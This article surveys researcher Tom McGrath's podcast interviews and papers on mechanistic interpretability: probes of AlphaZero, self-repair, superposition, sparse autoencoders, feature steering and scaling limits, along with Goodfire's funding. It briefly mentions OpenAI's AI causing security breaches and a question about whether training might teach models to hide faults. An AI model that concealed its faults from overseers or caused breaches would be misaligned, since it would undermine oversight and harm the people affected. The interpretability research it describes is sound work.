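# Tom McGrath's interviews on interpretability and Goodfire

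## McGrath's research at DeepMind and the record of his interviews

Tom McGrath is a machine-learning researcher and the chief scientist of Goodfire, a company he co-founded in 2024 to study what happens inside neural networks, the trained programs behind chatbots, image generators and modern chess engines. He works on mechanistic interpretability, the study of a trained network's internal parts to learn how it computes its outputs. An automatic training process adjusts a very large set of numbers in the network until the outputs are good, but it does not produce a description of the method the network uses. McGrath has tried to work out these methods, first at Google's laboratory DeepMind and then at Goodfire.

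McGrath started out in applied mathematics and statistics. He told Nathan Labenz's podcast, The Cognitive Revolution, that he began to suspect in 2016, during his PhD, that AI would be important, and he moved towards machine learning. He joined DeepMind's safety team in 2019, took up interpretability there and left in late 2023. In *Thomas McGrath*, a short biography for the research-mentoring programme MATS, he also mentions work on training data, the quality of the human feedback used to tune chatbots, and the evaluation of general-purpose game-playing and robotic agents. Goodfire credits him with founding DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team.

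After leaving DeepMind, McGrath spent some time at South Park Commons, a community in San Francisco. He was still excited about interpretability but unsure what to do with it. He told Labenz that one of the great questions about it is what it is good for. He thought it was probably good for a lot, and that "the best way to test that is to start a company". Mutual contacts introduced him to Dan Balsam and Eric Ho, who had both just resigned from the recruiting start-up RippleMatch with much the same plan. Contrary Research, an investor's research arm, dates Goodfire's founding to June 2024, with Ho as chief executive and Balsam as chief technology officer.

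McGrath also said that some techniques make for a good paper but disappoint anyone who tries to use them, while others are already good enough. He expected to find out which were which by testing them with users.

### The interviews

McGrath has given Labenz three long interviews. Balsam took part in all of them, and each came around the time of a funding round:

- 17 August 2024: The Cognitive Revolution's *Popular Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). Goodfire had raised $7 million in seed funding, with Lightspeed Ventures leading.
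- 29 May 2025: The Cognitive Revolution's *Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025). Goodfire had raised $50 million, with Menlo Ventures leading. Of that, $1 million came from the AI company Anthropic, its first investment in another company.
- 5 March 2026: The Cognitive Revolution's *Don’t Fight Backprop* (2026). Goodfire had raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion.

Goodfire's price has gone up since. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported that OpenAI had considered buying the company. Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders spoke with Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026, while their staff were investigating how OpenAI's own AI had caused security breaches.

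Labenz disclosed in the first episode that he had put a very small amount of money into Goodfire's seed round, and called himself an interested party. He does ask hard questions. In 2024 he asked for the sceptic's case, and in 2026 he pressed both guests on whether their training methods might teach a model to hide its faults. But the conversations are sympathetic and were timed to good news for the company, so their technical claims need checking against published research. It also matters which founder is talking. Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net* is an interview with Ho, so its optimism about what Goodfire's tools have achieved is his, not McGrath's.

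The transcripts are not fully reliable either. The page for The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop* carries a notice that software produced the text and that it may contain mistakes, including about who is speaking. The transcript of The Cognitive Revolution's *Mechanistic Interpretability* has obvious errors, such as "Gunfire" and "GoodAI" for Goodfire. ReLU, a standard mathematical function inside networks, appears as "value", which could badly mislead a reader new to the subject. The transcript also attributes a boast about the company's researchers to Labenz, though it only makes sense from a founder, and attributes a request for clarification to Balsam, though it sounds like the host. A swapped label does little harm where the two guests agree, but it could matter more for a prediction or an admission of doubt.

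### Networks, activations and probes

A neural network turns its input into numbers and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer does fairly simple arithmetic on them using weights, which are numbers set during training. The numbers computed inside the network as it processes an input are called activations. Unlike the weights, they depend on the input.

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token gets its own list of numbers, called the residual stream, and every layer reads from that list and adds something to it. In 2024, McGrath said the list has 4,096 numbers per token in the version of Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, and 16,384 in the version with 405 billion. Balsam compared the residual stream to a computer's working memory, with each layer as a piece of code that updates shared variables. McGrath extended the comparison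 to a program with many threads, one for each token. Components called attention heads move information from earlier tokens to later ones, and others called multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) process each token separately.

McGrath illustrated the division of labour with the name Michael Jordan, which the model receives as two tokens. The first couple of layers combine them into something like a single entry for the person. MLPs in the early-to-middle layers then add facts about him to the residual stream, any of which might be useful later. If the sentence turns out to be about what sport he plays, attention in later layers picks out the relevant fact, and the last layers select a word. McGrath called this an "incredibly low resolution sketch" and said parts of it were intuition.

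Much of the evidence for the sketch comes from two methods. With the logit lens, a researcher takes the activations from an intermediate layer and feeds them into the model's output stage, skipping the remaining layers. In early layers this gives nonsense, but in later layers the predictions gradually converge on the final answer. With causal tracing, the researcher corrupts the whole computation and restores one piece at a time to find a piece that brings back the right answer. McGrath said that for factual questions, this piece is often an MLP about a third of the way through the model.

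The opposite experiment is ablation, in which researchers remove one part of a working network, or overwrite its output with something irrelevant, and see what changes. It is the obvious way to find out what a part does, but McGrath's work showed how it can go wrong.

A feature is a concept or property that a network represents internally, and researchers often model it as a direction in the space of activations. A probe is a small classifier that they train to read such a property from the activations. In its simplest form it computes

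prediction = w · z + b

where z is the list of activations, w a list of weights that the researcher fits to labelled examples, and b a constant. If the probe predicts well on examples it has never seen, then information about the property is present in z, in a form simple enough for a weighted sum to extract. Researchers keep probes simple on purpose. A powerful enough probe could work out the property for itself from raw data, and then its success would reveal nothing about the network.

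### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

DeepMind introduced the program AlphaZero in 2017. It learned chess by playing against itself, with the rules but no human games to copy, and became far stronger than any person. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov, Tomašev and colleagues (2022) used probes to test whether it had arrived at human ideas about chess in the process.

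The team took many of their concepts from Stockfish, a conventional chess engine. At the time, Stockfish scored positions with a hand-written formula that had separate terms for material (the pieces each side has left), king safety, mobility, threats and other features. The team wrote short programs to detect further concepts. They then computed the true value of every concept on a large collection of positions from human games, ran the same positions through AlphaZero, and fitted a linear probe to the activations of each layer. A penalty on the probe's weights pushed most of them to zero, so the probe used relatively few activations. The team repeated this for snapshots of the network from across a training run of about a million steps. This showed where in the network a probe could read each concept, and from what point in training.

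Probes could detect many of the human concepts. Their accuracy often rose over several successive layers, as one would expect if the network builds up a concept in stages.

For roughly the first 25,000 training steps, AlphaZero had almost no preference among opening moves. It then adopted 1.e4, the advance of the king's pawn by two squares, within about 10,000 steps, or 1% of training. The team also tried to predict AlphaZero's evaluation of positions from the human concepts. Early in training, the prediction depended mostly on material, and the worth of each piece settled near the values that beginners learn (one for a pawn, three for a knight or bishop, five for a rook, nine for a queen). Mobility and king safety gained influence later.

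Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the paper's authors, looked at games between successive snapshots and saw a similar order. Between 16,000 and 32,000 steps, the program came to understand material well. By 64,000 it understood king safety much better, and by 128,000 it was better at judging which attacks would succeed. Its development only partly matched the history of human chess. Recorded human play began with a narrow set of openings and broadened over the centuries, whereas AlphaZero began by trying everything and narrowed down.

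A successful probe shows that information about a concept is present in the network, but not whether the network uses it to choose a move. The probe may also be detecting something that correlates with the concept. For example, a player whose king is in danger is usually worse off in several other ways. Researchers can also probe only for concepts that somebody has thought to label, so the method cannot find an idea that AlphaZero has and people lack.

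McGrath drew on this work in an August 2024 conversation about whether different networks learn similar things. His example was the pin, an attack on a piece that cannot move away without exposing a more valuable piece behind it. A player who does not know what a pin is, he said, is "gonna have a really bad time playing chess". Because such facts are part of the game, he expects them to shape the internals of any network that plays it well, including one that has never seen a human game. The argument is plausible, and AlphaZero is a good case for it because it could not have copied the concepts from people. However, the claim covers many kinds of networks, and this study examined only AlphaZero.

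In a follow-up paper, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev, McGrath and colleagues (2023) looked for concepts that AlphaZero uses and people lack. They searched its activations for directions that separate the lines of play it prefers from those it considers and rejects. They kept only concepts that were teachable, meaning that a weaker snapshot of AlphaZero improved after training on examples of them, and novel by comparison with human games. Four top grandmasters then solved puzzles built around these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried fresh puzzles on the same concepts. All four scored better on the fresh puzzles. With only four players, it is hard to separate the effect of the teaching from that of ordinary practice, and the grandmasters may not have learned the concepts the researchers had in mind. Still, the study was an early attempt to extract new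 knowledge from a model and teach it to people, which McGrath later made one of Goodfire's aims.

### Self-repair

Unlike probes, ablation seems to provide evidence about what a network actually uses. By 2022, though, researchers had reason to doubt that a part does little just because removing it makes no difference. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien, Conmy and colleagues (2022) found attention heads in the small language model GPT-2 that copy the right name into the end of a sentence. When they removed those heads, the model's preference for the right name fell by only about 5%, because other heads took over the copying.

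McGrath, Rahtz, Kramár and colleagues (2023) studied this more systematically in *The Hydra Effect*, named after the monster that grows new heads when it loses one. They gave factual-recall prompts to a DeepMind language model with 7 billion weights and compared two measures of how much each layer matters. Both concern the logit, the score the model gives a candidate next word.

The first measure is the direct effect. Since every layer simply adds to the residual stream, a researcher can take one layer's addition, pass it through the output stage, and see how much it contributes to the score of the answer. The second is the total effect. Here the researcher replaces the layer's output with its output on an unrelated prompt, lets all the later layers run as usual, and records how far the score drops. If the later layers carried on as before, the two measures would roughly agree, and so the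 gap between them measures the repair:

compensation = direct effect − total effect

As an invented example, suppose a layer contributes 2 points to the score of the right answer, but removing the layer lowers the score by only 0.5. The later layers have made up the other 1.5 points. McGrath and colleagues found such gaps in the middle of the model, where the direct effect was often well above the total effect and the two measures correlated poorly.

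They traced the gap to two sources. When an attention layer was removed, a later one contributed more than usual, and some late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the leading answer, lowered it less. Removing one layer changed the behaviour of only a few later ones. Self-repair also appeared in a model trained without dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a network during training. Dropout encourages a network to develop backups, so self-repair is much harder to explain in a model trained without it.

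Later the same year McGrath co-authored *Copy Suppression* (2023) with McDougall, Conmy, Rushing and colleagues. *Copy Suppression* details one mechanism, in which a head in GPT-2 lowers the score of a word that the model is about to repeat from earlier in the text. If a researcher removes the heads that were promoting that word, this head suppresses the word less. From the outside this looks like repair, although no backup has switched on. The mechanism explained 39% of the self-repair in the narrow task they examined.

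Rushing and Nanda (2024) then studied single attention heads across several families of models, using ordinary text, in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*. They found self-repair throughout, but it was partial and erratic. On some prompts the later layers overcompensated, leaving the answer with a higher score than before. Part of the self-repair came from the way these models rescale the residual stream to a standard size just before the output stage. Removing a component can make the stream smaller, so the rescaling enlarges everything that remains. This alone could restore up to about 30% of a head's direct effect. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) tested whole layers in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*. Models kept 72% to 95% of their original accuracy at predicting the next word after the researchers deleted a layer or swapped two adjacent ones.

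This work is a few years old, and the models were small by today's standards. The later studies suggest a mixture of overlapping parts, reduced suppression, and rescaling more than an emergency system. The warning about ablation applies under either interpretation.

McGrath does not bring up self-repair in any of the three conversations with Labenz, so his views on it come from the papers. The closest he comes is a remark in March 2026 that a network blocked from learning something in its middle layers during training will learn it with later components. That kind of learning takes place over many examples, whereas the Hydra effect happens within a single pass through a trained model. In August 2024 he described a worst case for his field, a feature that nobody can interpret even though removing it badly damages the model's output. Self-repair does not undermine that use of ablation, because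 damage that appears despite any repair is good evidence that the feature matters. But when a model still works normally after a part is removed, it is risky to conclude that the part did nothing.

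## The August 2024 interview: sparse autoencoders, steering and scientific models

McGrath's first conversation with Labenz was mostly about a different obstacle. Neurons are the obvious parts of a network to study, but most of them had seemed to make no sense. A neuron is a single unit inside an MLP that computes one number, which is large for some inputs and near zero for others. It multiplies a fixed list of weights by that number and adds the result to the residual stream.

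### Why single neurons were hard to read

Researchers have occasionally found a neuron that tracks one clear concept. Labenz brought up a network that OpenAI trained in 2017 to predict the next letter of Amazon reviews, in which one neuron tracked whether the review was favourable. But McGrath told The Cognitive Revolution that most single neurons soon turned out not to track anything so meaningful. One could describe the network as spreading each concept over many neurons, but that description does not help anyone find the concepts.

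McGrath said the clue was the polysemantic neuron, which responds to several apparently unrelated concepts. He gave the example of a neuron in an image network that responds to both car wheels and cat ears. Interpretation might be hopeless if neurons responded to everything, but a neuron that responds to two, three or four things suggested to him "a manageable level of structure". He gave much of the credit to Chris Olah, whose group at Anthropic kept working on the problem.

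The group's explanation was superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap slightly. The residual stream of Llama 3 8B has 4,096 numbers per token, so at most 4,096 directions in it can be exactly perpendicular. If every concept needed a direction free of interference from all the others, the model could hold only 4,096 concepts. Nearly perpendicular directions are far more plentiful. Two directions picked at random in a space of d dimensions typically overlap (have a cosine) of about

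1/√d = 1/√4096 = 1/64

which puts them within about one degree of perpendicular.

The small overlaps add up, though. If k features are active at strength 1 and a researcher checks the direction of an absent feature, the false reading will be around √k/64. That is 0.07 with 20 active features, which is easy to tell from a true reading of 1, but with 4,096 active features the false reading would be as large as a true one. Superposition therefore depends on few features being active at once, which is plausible for text because any one passage is about only a few things.

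McGrath described three pressures on how a model arranges its features. A very important concept gets a neuron to itself, because interference would be harmful. The other concepts have to share the remaining space. Related concepts tend to get related directions, so that a model can store an object's attributes separately rather than every combination of them. He did not present this as settled, and thought the field's understanding had barely advanced since Anthropic's *Toy Models of Superposition* two years earlier. When Labenz asked whether colliding features explain some of chatbots' strange behaviour, he said nobody knew.

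Polysemanticity is something researchers observe in neurons, and superposition is one possible cause. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists others. For instance, a network might have no more features than neurons, but represent them along perpendicular directions that do not line up with the neurons. Every neuron would then look like a mixture of features, even without superposition.

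### Cammarata's essay and its critics

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a colleague of McGrath's at Goodfire, argued that the field had misread the evidence. Cammarata had worked with Olah on the image network InceptionV1, the source of the best-known polysemantic neurons, and was an adviser to Goodfire in 2024. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), he writes that the most famous of these neurons responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars. McGrath's wheels and ears may be a loose recollection of it. Cammarata now believes that the neuron detects a V shape common to both, according to Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), which summarises coverage in MIT Technology Review. On that reading the neuron detects a single feature, and it looks mixed only to people who sort its inputs by the names of objects.

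Cammarata blames the rest of the mess in InceptionV1 on flaws in its architecture and on weak tools. Early researchers found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. He retrained the network with standard improvements developed since, keeping its size and training data the same, and found 99% to 100% of that layer easy to interpret. In smaller versions, neurons covered broader concepts, such as cars in general instead of particular kinds of car. Superposition would predict neurons that combine unrelated things.

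His evidence for language models is more preliminary. He counts a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles", and estimates that in the open model Qwen3-32B about 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. He thinks most of the apparent mixtures arise because neurons come to respond to related inputs during training. One neuron, for example, detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself". He admits that the percentages depend on what counts as one thing. This dependence seems the weakest part of the argument, because someone who has watched the neuron change during training can connect "iy" to "do it yourself", and a generous enough reader can find a link between almost any two inputs.

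The critics Newsroom America quotes have different complaints. Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch and said it doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how a top model works, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, found it interesting but not a significant update to the big picture. Hilton's complaint could hold even if Cammarata is right about every neuron, because labeling each part does not explain what millions of parts compute together. Cammarata agrees that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

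McGrath has since co-authored a paper that makes a version of the claim. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), studies the neurons of a newer Qwen model. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each pass through the model raised its loss (its average prediction error) by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role, or one that mattered far more than the others. Given only a short description of a neuron, an AI judge could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage, although the comparison was with random text, which is a fairly easy test. The paper concedes that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, but its findings differ greatly from McGrath's 2024 view that most single neurons do nothing meaningful.

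Research from outside Goodfire is divided on whether neurons are good units for interpretation. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in a Llama model responds to both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel of John. The two inputs are unrelated, but the neuron promotes the word "John" in both cases. They found a neuron adding two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. By contrast, *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that in AlexNet, an older image network, neurons gave less complete and less understandable explanations than principal components, which are directions that a standard statistical method finds across many neurons.

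*LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026), repeated the switching-off test on 23 open models. With the same 2.9% limit on the rise in loss, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as model size increased, but the largest model needed about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest. The largest model is therefore cleaner when judged by the share of neurons it needs, but not when judged by the number somebody would have to read.

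Clean neurons would not eliminate superposition in the residual stream, either. McGrath's rule of thumb is that an MLP is four times as wide as the stream. Llama 3 8B would then have roughly half a million neurons across its 32 layers, all writing to the same 4,096 numbers, so their directions have to overlap. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) similarly argue in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that even a perfect set of features would have to share the narrow residual stream, which creates apparent connections between unrelated parts.

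### How a sparse autoencoder works and what it costs

In 2024 the favoured remedy was the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which represents a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. McGrath called it "a fancy MLP" and said the breakthrough had come largely from having the courage to try a very wide one. He compared the change to biology moving from drawing single cells under a microscope to sequencing in bulk.

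Researchers first run a language model on a great deal of text and save the activations from one site, such as the residual stream after a middle layer. Call one of these lists x. The SAE's encoder turns x into a much longer list f, with one entry per feature:

f = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

ReLU replaces every negative number with zero, so a feature is either off or on to some positive degree. The decoder then tries to rebuild the original:

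x̂ = W₂f + b₂

Each column of W₂ is the direction of one feature, and x̂ is the sum of the active directions, each in proportion to its strength, plus a constant. Training adjusts all these weights to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second adds up the strengths of the active features, and λ sets how heavily to penalise them. A higher λ makes the SAE use fewer features but reconstruct x less well. Designers usually also fix the length of the feature directions, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by making f tiny and the directions long. Finally, people or another language model look at the passages where each feature is active and try to name what the passages have in common.

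Some features never activate again after early training, which wastes capacity. McGrath said the field took a long time to fix this. Most of the computation for a single SAE goes into running the language model to collect activations, so Goodfire saved the activations to disk and reused them to try many SAE designs.

Labenz asked why nobody builds language models this way to begin with. McGrath first pointed to size. Goodfire's SAE for one site in the 8-billion-parameter Llama might have 3 billion parameters, and he saw no reason not to use 12 billion. Nearly all of an SAE's parameters are in two matrices, each with 4,096 numbers per feature, so 3 billion is enough for about 370,000 features. A full account of the model would need an SAE for the residual stream, the attention output and the MLP output at every layer, or 96 SAEs in all. Even at 3 billion parameters each, they would total 288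 billion, 36 times as many as the model has.

His second answer was lost performance. When researchers replace x with x̂ and let the model carry on, its predictions get worse. McGrath said that SAEs recover a percentage of the loss in the mid-nineties. The usual formula is

loss recovered = (L₀ − L_SAE) / (L₀ − L)

where L is the model's normal loss, L_SAE its loss with the SAE inserted, and L₀ its loss with the activations at that site set to zero. As an invented example, if L is 2 and L₀ is 10, recovering 95% leaves a loss of 2.4. That may not sound like much, but McGrath pointed out that companies spend a great deal of money to lower the loss by a decimal point, and that such a gap could separate a $1 million model from a $10 million one.

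McGrath may have been too gentle. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq (2024) estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time typically made a model predict no better than one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. The researcher Leo Gao agreed in a reply that the zero baseline gives "misleadingly big numbers", because wiping out one site makes a model so bad that almost anything looks good by comparison. Loss recovered was one of two measures, along with the number of features active at once, that McGrath thought had finally given interpretability researchers something to compete on.

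If neurons can replace SAE features, much of this effort can be avoided. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons give as sparse a set of features as SAEs do, and used them to trace circuits without training a dictionary first.

### Steering with features

Because each SAE feature comes with a direction, researchers can use it to change a model as well as to read it. In the simplest form of steering they add a multiple of the direction to the residual stream while the model runs:

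x′ = x + αd

Here d is the feature's direction and α sets how far to turn the feature up, or down if α is negative. The later layers then continue the computation from x′. Anthropic's 2024 public demonstration, Golden Gate Claude, held a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge at an artificially high value.

McGrath said a single fixed edit like this is easy to serve because the company can build it into the model. Anthropic had found about 34 million features, but users of the demonstration could not change any of the others. He wanted to serve a model "with all the dials attached", so that different users could adjust different features at the same time. Balsam described the unsolved engineering problems and announced the first step, a research preview in which people would talk to a Llama model, explore its features and adjust them.

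Later experiments suggest that steering can be less dependable than the formula implies. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single steering vector that made a language model do four different tasks at four values of α, which shows that increasing α does not always strengthen the same effect. He also trained two vectors that each steered well for one task but, when added together, steered for a third, unrelated task. He set out to find such vectors, so they may be rare among SAE features, and he accepts that adding vectors often works well.

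In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) also steered open models with a simpler tool, the output directions of single neurons. These need no extra training and worked about as well as trained methods. The neurons were less good at detecting harmful text, where they beat keyword search but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

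### McGrath's answers to sceptics

Asked for the sceptic's case, McGrath started with the claim that models contain concepts nobody can interpret. He thought sceptics had been retreating for years, first saying that there was nothing meaningful to find, then that whatever people found was unimportant, and now pointing to ever subtler gaps. He did expect some concepts to be very hard to interpret, as researchers had been starting with the easiest ones. But people had worked out relativity and built rockets, he said, and "we could probably understand some more features".

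This is a fair reply to the claim that understanding is impossible, but a weaker one to the claim that it will be partial. Unexplained concepts may account for some of the few per cent of loss that an SAE fails to recover, and Hilton's 0.01% is an estimate of how much researchers have understood, not of how much they could. McGrath himself said that interpreting everything might never be worthwhile.

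He then addressed the worry that for any given job some other method will be better, such as fine-tuning (training a finished model a little further). He thought this unlikely and borrowed an analogy from a friend. Farmers got wheat into a pretty good state over a long time by keeping the plants they liked and discarding the rest, but genetic engineers can now make changes directly. He likened fine-tuning to the older method, and considered tuning on human feedback effective but brittle.

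The analogy assumes that engineers know what a change will do, and Hewitt's vectors put that in doubt. Two of the largest interpretability teams have also moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Smith and colleagues, 2025) announced that their team at Google DeepMind would stop focusing on ambitious reverse-engineering, work directly on safety problems and measure its progress by results. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar shift at Anthropic towards work that could help with safety within about 18 months.

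Neither team has concluded that looking inside models is useless. One of Lindsey's reasons for the change is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they write may catch less. That supports McGrath's belief that interpretability would find uses, but it is less favorable to the idea that the way to find them is to decompose the model completely.

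### Getting new science out of models

McGrath also wanted to look inside models for scientific knowledge. Models of protein structure, quantum chemistry and the weather were beginning to predict better than the best scientific theories. He argued that such a model probably contains information that the theories lack, and that interpretability is one of the best ways to get it out. Interpretability also leaves engineers free to build the model however they like. Better predictions are useful by themselves, but he said that scientists "also just want to know".

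Finding information in a model does not mean understanding it, which leaves a gap in the argument. The physicist Mario Krenn expects computers to produce solutions in physics that physicists cannot follow, and calls this the "dystopia of future science", according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a book excerpt in MIT Technology Review. He thinks tools, perhaps AI tools, could break such solutions into manageable pieces. The magazine said it was hard to judge how completely even the grandmasters who improved at the AlphaZero puzzles had understood the ideas.

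Labenz wondered whether training one model on language and many sciences together would take it well past human experts. McGrath doubted it. He suspected that training on ten such tasks would produce "10 models in a trench coat", meaning ten separate models inside what looks like a single system. He had been struck by how little DeepMind's Gato, one network trained on many games and robot tasks, seemed to transfer between tasks. Models that handle both images and text also seemed to combine the two less smoothly than they combine topics within language. And even if some knowledge did transfer, people who run a weather model all day would not want to pay for its ability to handle French.

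Labenz had the opposite intuition, since a chatbot can write a sonnet about chemistry with no obvious separation between the poetry and the chemistry. McGrath allowed that he might not be imaginative enough, and his evidence covered only systems from 2024 and earlier. If he is right, scientists cannot simply ask a chatbot what its weather-predicting part has learned. McGrath imagined a model that connects to another model's activations and explains them, but he called it a pipe dream and said he would rather people did the explaining.

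By the March 2026 interview, Goodfire had worked with the biology company Prima Mente on a state-of-the-art model for predicting Alzheimer's diagnoses from cell-free DNA, the loose fragments that dying cells release into the blood. The Cognitive Revolution reported that the model based its predictions on the length of the fragments. McGrath credited the work to Balsam's team and mentioned it as an example of a model arranging a quantity along a curve in its activations, with similar lengths close together.

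This is the kind of result he had hoped for in 2024, because it turns an opaque prediction into a property that biologists can measure. For now, it is a finding about the model. Fragment length may differ between patients and healthy people because of the disease, or because of something associated with it in the data, such as age or how a clinic stored its blood samples. A direct test would predict diagnoses from fragment length alone, in new patients from other clinics, after matching the groups for such differences. Even if this worked, doctors would have a marker of the disease but no explanation of why the fragments differ.

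## The May 2025 interview: what current tools miss

In his second conversation with Labenz, on The Cognitive Revolution, McGrath was more specific about what was holding the field back. Labenz asked whether interpretability was short of computing power or algorithms, and McGrath said mainly algorithms. He would have liked to put a million dollars into a single training run for an interpretability tool and feel he had got a million dollars' worth of information. The money was available, but he did not think anyone could yet spend it productively that way.

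Language models have the transformer, a network design that kept improving as companies made it larger. McGrath said interpretability has no equivalent, and that researchers may need to understand models better before they can create such a design. He therefore emphasized tinkering, where researchers look at activations without a firm hypothesis and notice something odd.

One of his examples was feature absorption. Researchers training probes to detect the first letter of a token found that an SAE's feature for "starts with A" could stay off for a particular word, such as "aardvark", that had its own feature. The sparsity penalty encourages this. Suppose a model represents "aardvark" as the sum of two perpendicular directions of length 1, one for the letter and one for the animal. With a separate feature for each, the penalised strengths add up to 2. With one merged feature pointing along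 the sum, the strength is only √2, or about 1.41, so training favours the merged feature and the letter feature stays off for "aardvark".

As far as McGrath knew, nobody had predicted this. It prompted a new design, the Matryoshka SAE, which trains its features in nested groups. A small first group has to reconstruct as much as it can, and later groups fill in the detail, which helps general features stay general.

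### Two gaps

Labenz pointed out that biologists are fairly sure genes are real, whereas an SAE feature looks more like an approximation. McGrath split this worry into two gaps, one between the model and the SAE's imperfect copy of it, and another between a feature and the label someone gives it.

Better engineering can narrow the gap between the model and its copy. The original penalty on feature strengths makes every feature weaker than it should be, which harms the reconstruction. Newer designs reduce this problem. JumpReLU leaves a feature at full strength once it passes a threshold, and batch top-K keeps only the strongest features across a batch of inputs. End-to-end SAEs are also trained to limit how much worse the model predicts with the SAE inserted.

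McGrath also wanted a better idea of what makes a feature a natural unit. He suggested that a feature should take part in other computations that make sense, and he expected things to look cleaner once researchers moved from single layers to circuits. But Bushnaq, whose estimate of the damage done by one SAE was already severe, noted that studying circuits means inserting SAEs at several layers at once, which may degrade the model further.

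McGrath credited Cammarata with the usual method, in which a language model labels features from passages, but called it "a little primitive". To identify a feature himself, he would also steer it, look at what it affects in later layers and compare it with related features. He thought the best language models might be able to run the same experiments if somebody built the right software around them.

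Balsam explained to The Cognitive Revolution why passages alone can mislead. Some features track a step in the model's computation, such as picking up a pattern from examples in the prompt, and a short excerpt may not show that step. In a genome model, a feature may correspond to something no biologist has described, in which case a language model's training data would not contain the explanation.

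It can be hard to tell which gap caused a failure. Suppose a researcher strengthens a feature labelled "anger" and the model starts writing in capital letters. The SAE may have found a feature for shouting that was given the wrong label, or it may have combined several things that the model represents separately. Steering alone will not distinguish between these explanations.

### Dark matter

If larger SAEs kept getting better, money could eventually close the gap between model and copy. McGrath cited a scaling study of what its authors, Josh Engels and collaborators, called the dark matter of sparse autoencoders. They asked whether SAEs would be on track to recover all of a model's activations if researchers kept making them larger. Their measure was the fraction of variance unexplained:

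FVU = Σ‖x − x̂‖² / Σ‖x − x̄‖²

Here x is an activation, x̂ the SAE's reconstruction and x̄ the average activation. An SAE that reconstructs every activation perfectly scores 0, and one that always outputs the average scores 1.

A simple scaling curve for an SAE of size n has the form

FVU = c + a·n⁻ᵇ

where a, b and c are constants that researchers fit to their results. If c is zero, the curve is a straight line on a plot with logarithmic axes, and the error keeps shrinking towards nothing. If c is above zero, the line bends and flattens out. As an invented example, let c be 0.10 and let the rest of the error halve with every tenfold increase in size. An SAE that starts at 0.30 goes to 0.20, then 0.15, then 0.125, and never gets below 0.10.

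According to McGrath, the study found that the curve bends. He did not know what the missing part was. It might be memorised material or structure that SAEs capture poorly. It might also be noise that doesn't affect the model's output, since the study measured errors in the activations rather than in the model's predictions. He said the result might look different if measured by loss recovered. The plain rise in the model's loss would be a better test, because loss recovered uses a baseline that makes results look good.

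Labenz objected that the scaling curves of language models have a floor too. McGrath replied that part of that floor comes from unpredictability in the text itself. If the same opening appears twice in the training text with two different continuations, even a perfect model cannot be sure which comes next. An SAE does not face this uncertainty, because the activation it has to reproduce is also its input. He suspected that newer designs would still leave dark matter, but he knew of no repeat of the experiment.

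Balsam raised the opposite problem. A wide enough SAE could have a separate feature for every example it had seen. Its reconstruction might then be excellent, even though it would explain almost nothing.

### Minimum description length

A better measure would penalise both Balsam's giant dictionary and inaccurate reconstruction. McGrath suggested minimum description length, the idea that the better of two equally accurate descriptions is the one that takes fewer bits to transmit. Michael Pearce, who had recently joined Goodfire, had co-written a paper applying it to SAEs. McGrath liked minimum description length because it combines sparsity and accuracy into one number. It also rewards relationships between features, which the ordinary sparsity penalty does not.

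Suppose a parent feature, say "animal", fires on 1 input in 16. A child feature, "dog", fires on half of those and never otherwise. The average cost in bits of reporting whether a feature with probability p is on is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Reporting the parent and child separately takes H(1/16) ≈ 0.34 bits per input for the parent and H(1/32) ≈ 0.20 for the child, or about 0.54 in total. But the child is always off when the parent is off, so it needs a report only on the 1 input in 16 where the parent is on. The child is on for half of those inputs, so each report takes one bit. That adds an average of 1/16 ≈ 0.06 bits per input to the parent's 0.34, for a total of about 0.40, roughly a quarter less than reporting them separately. A full count would also include the strengths of the features, the remaining error and the dictionary itself.

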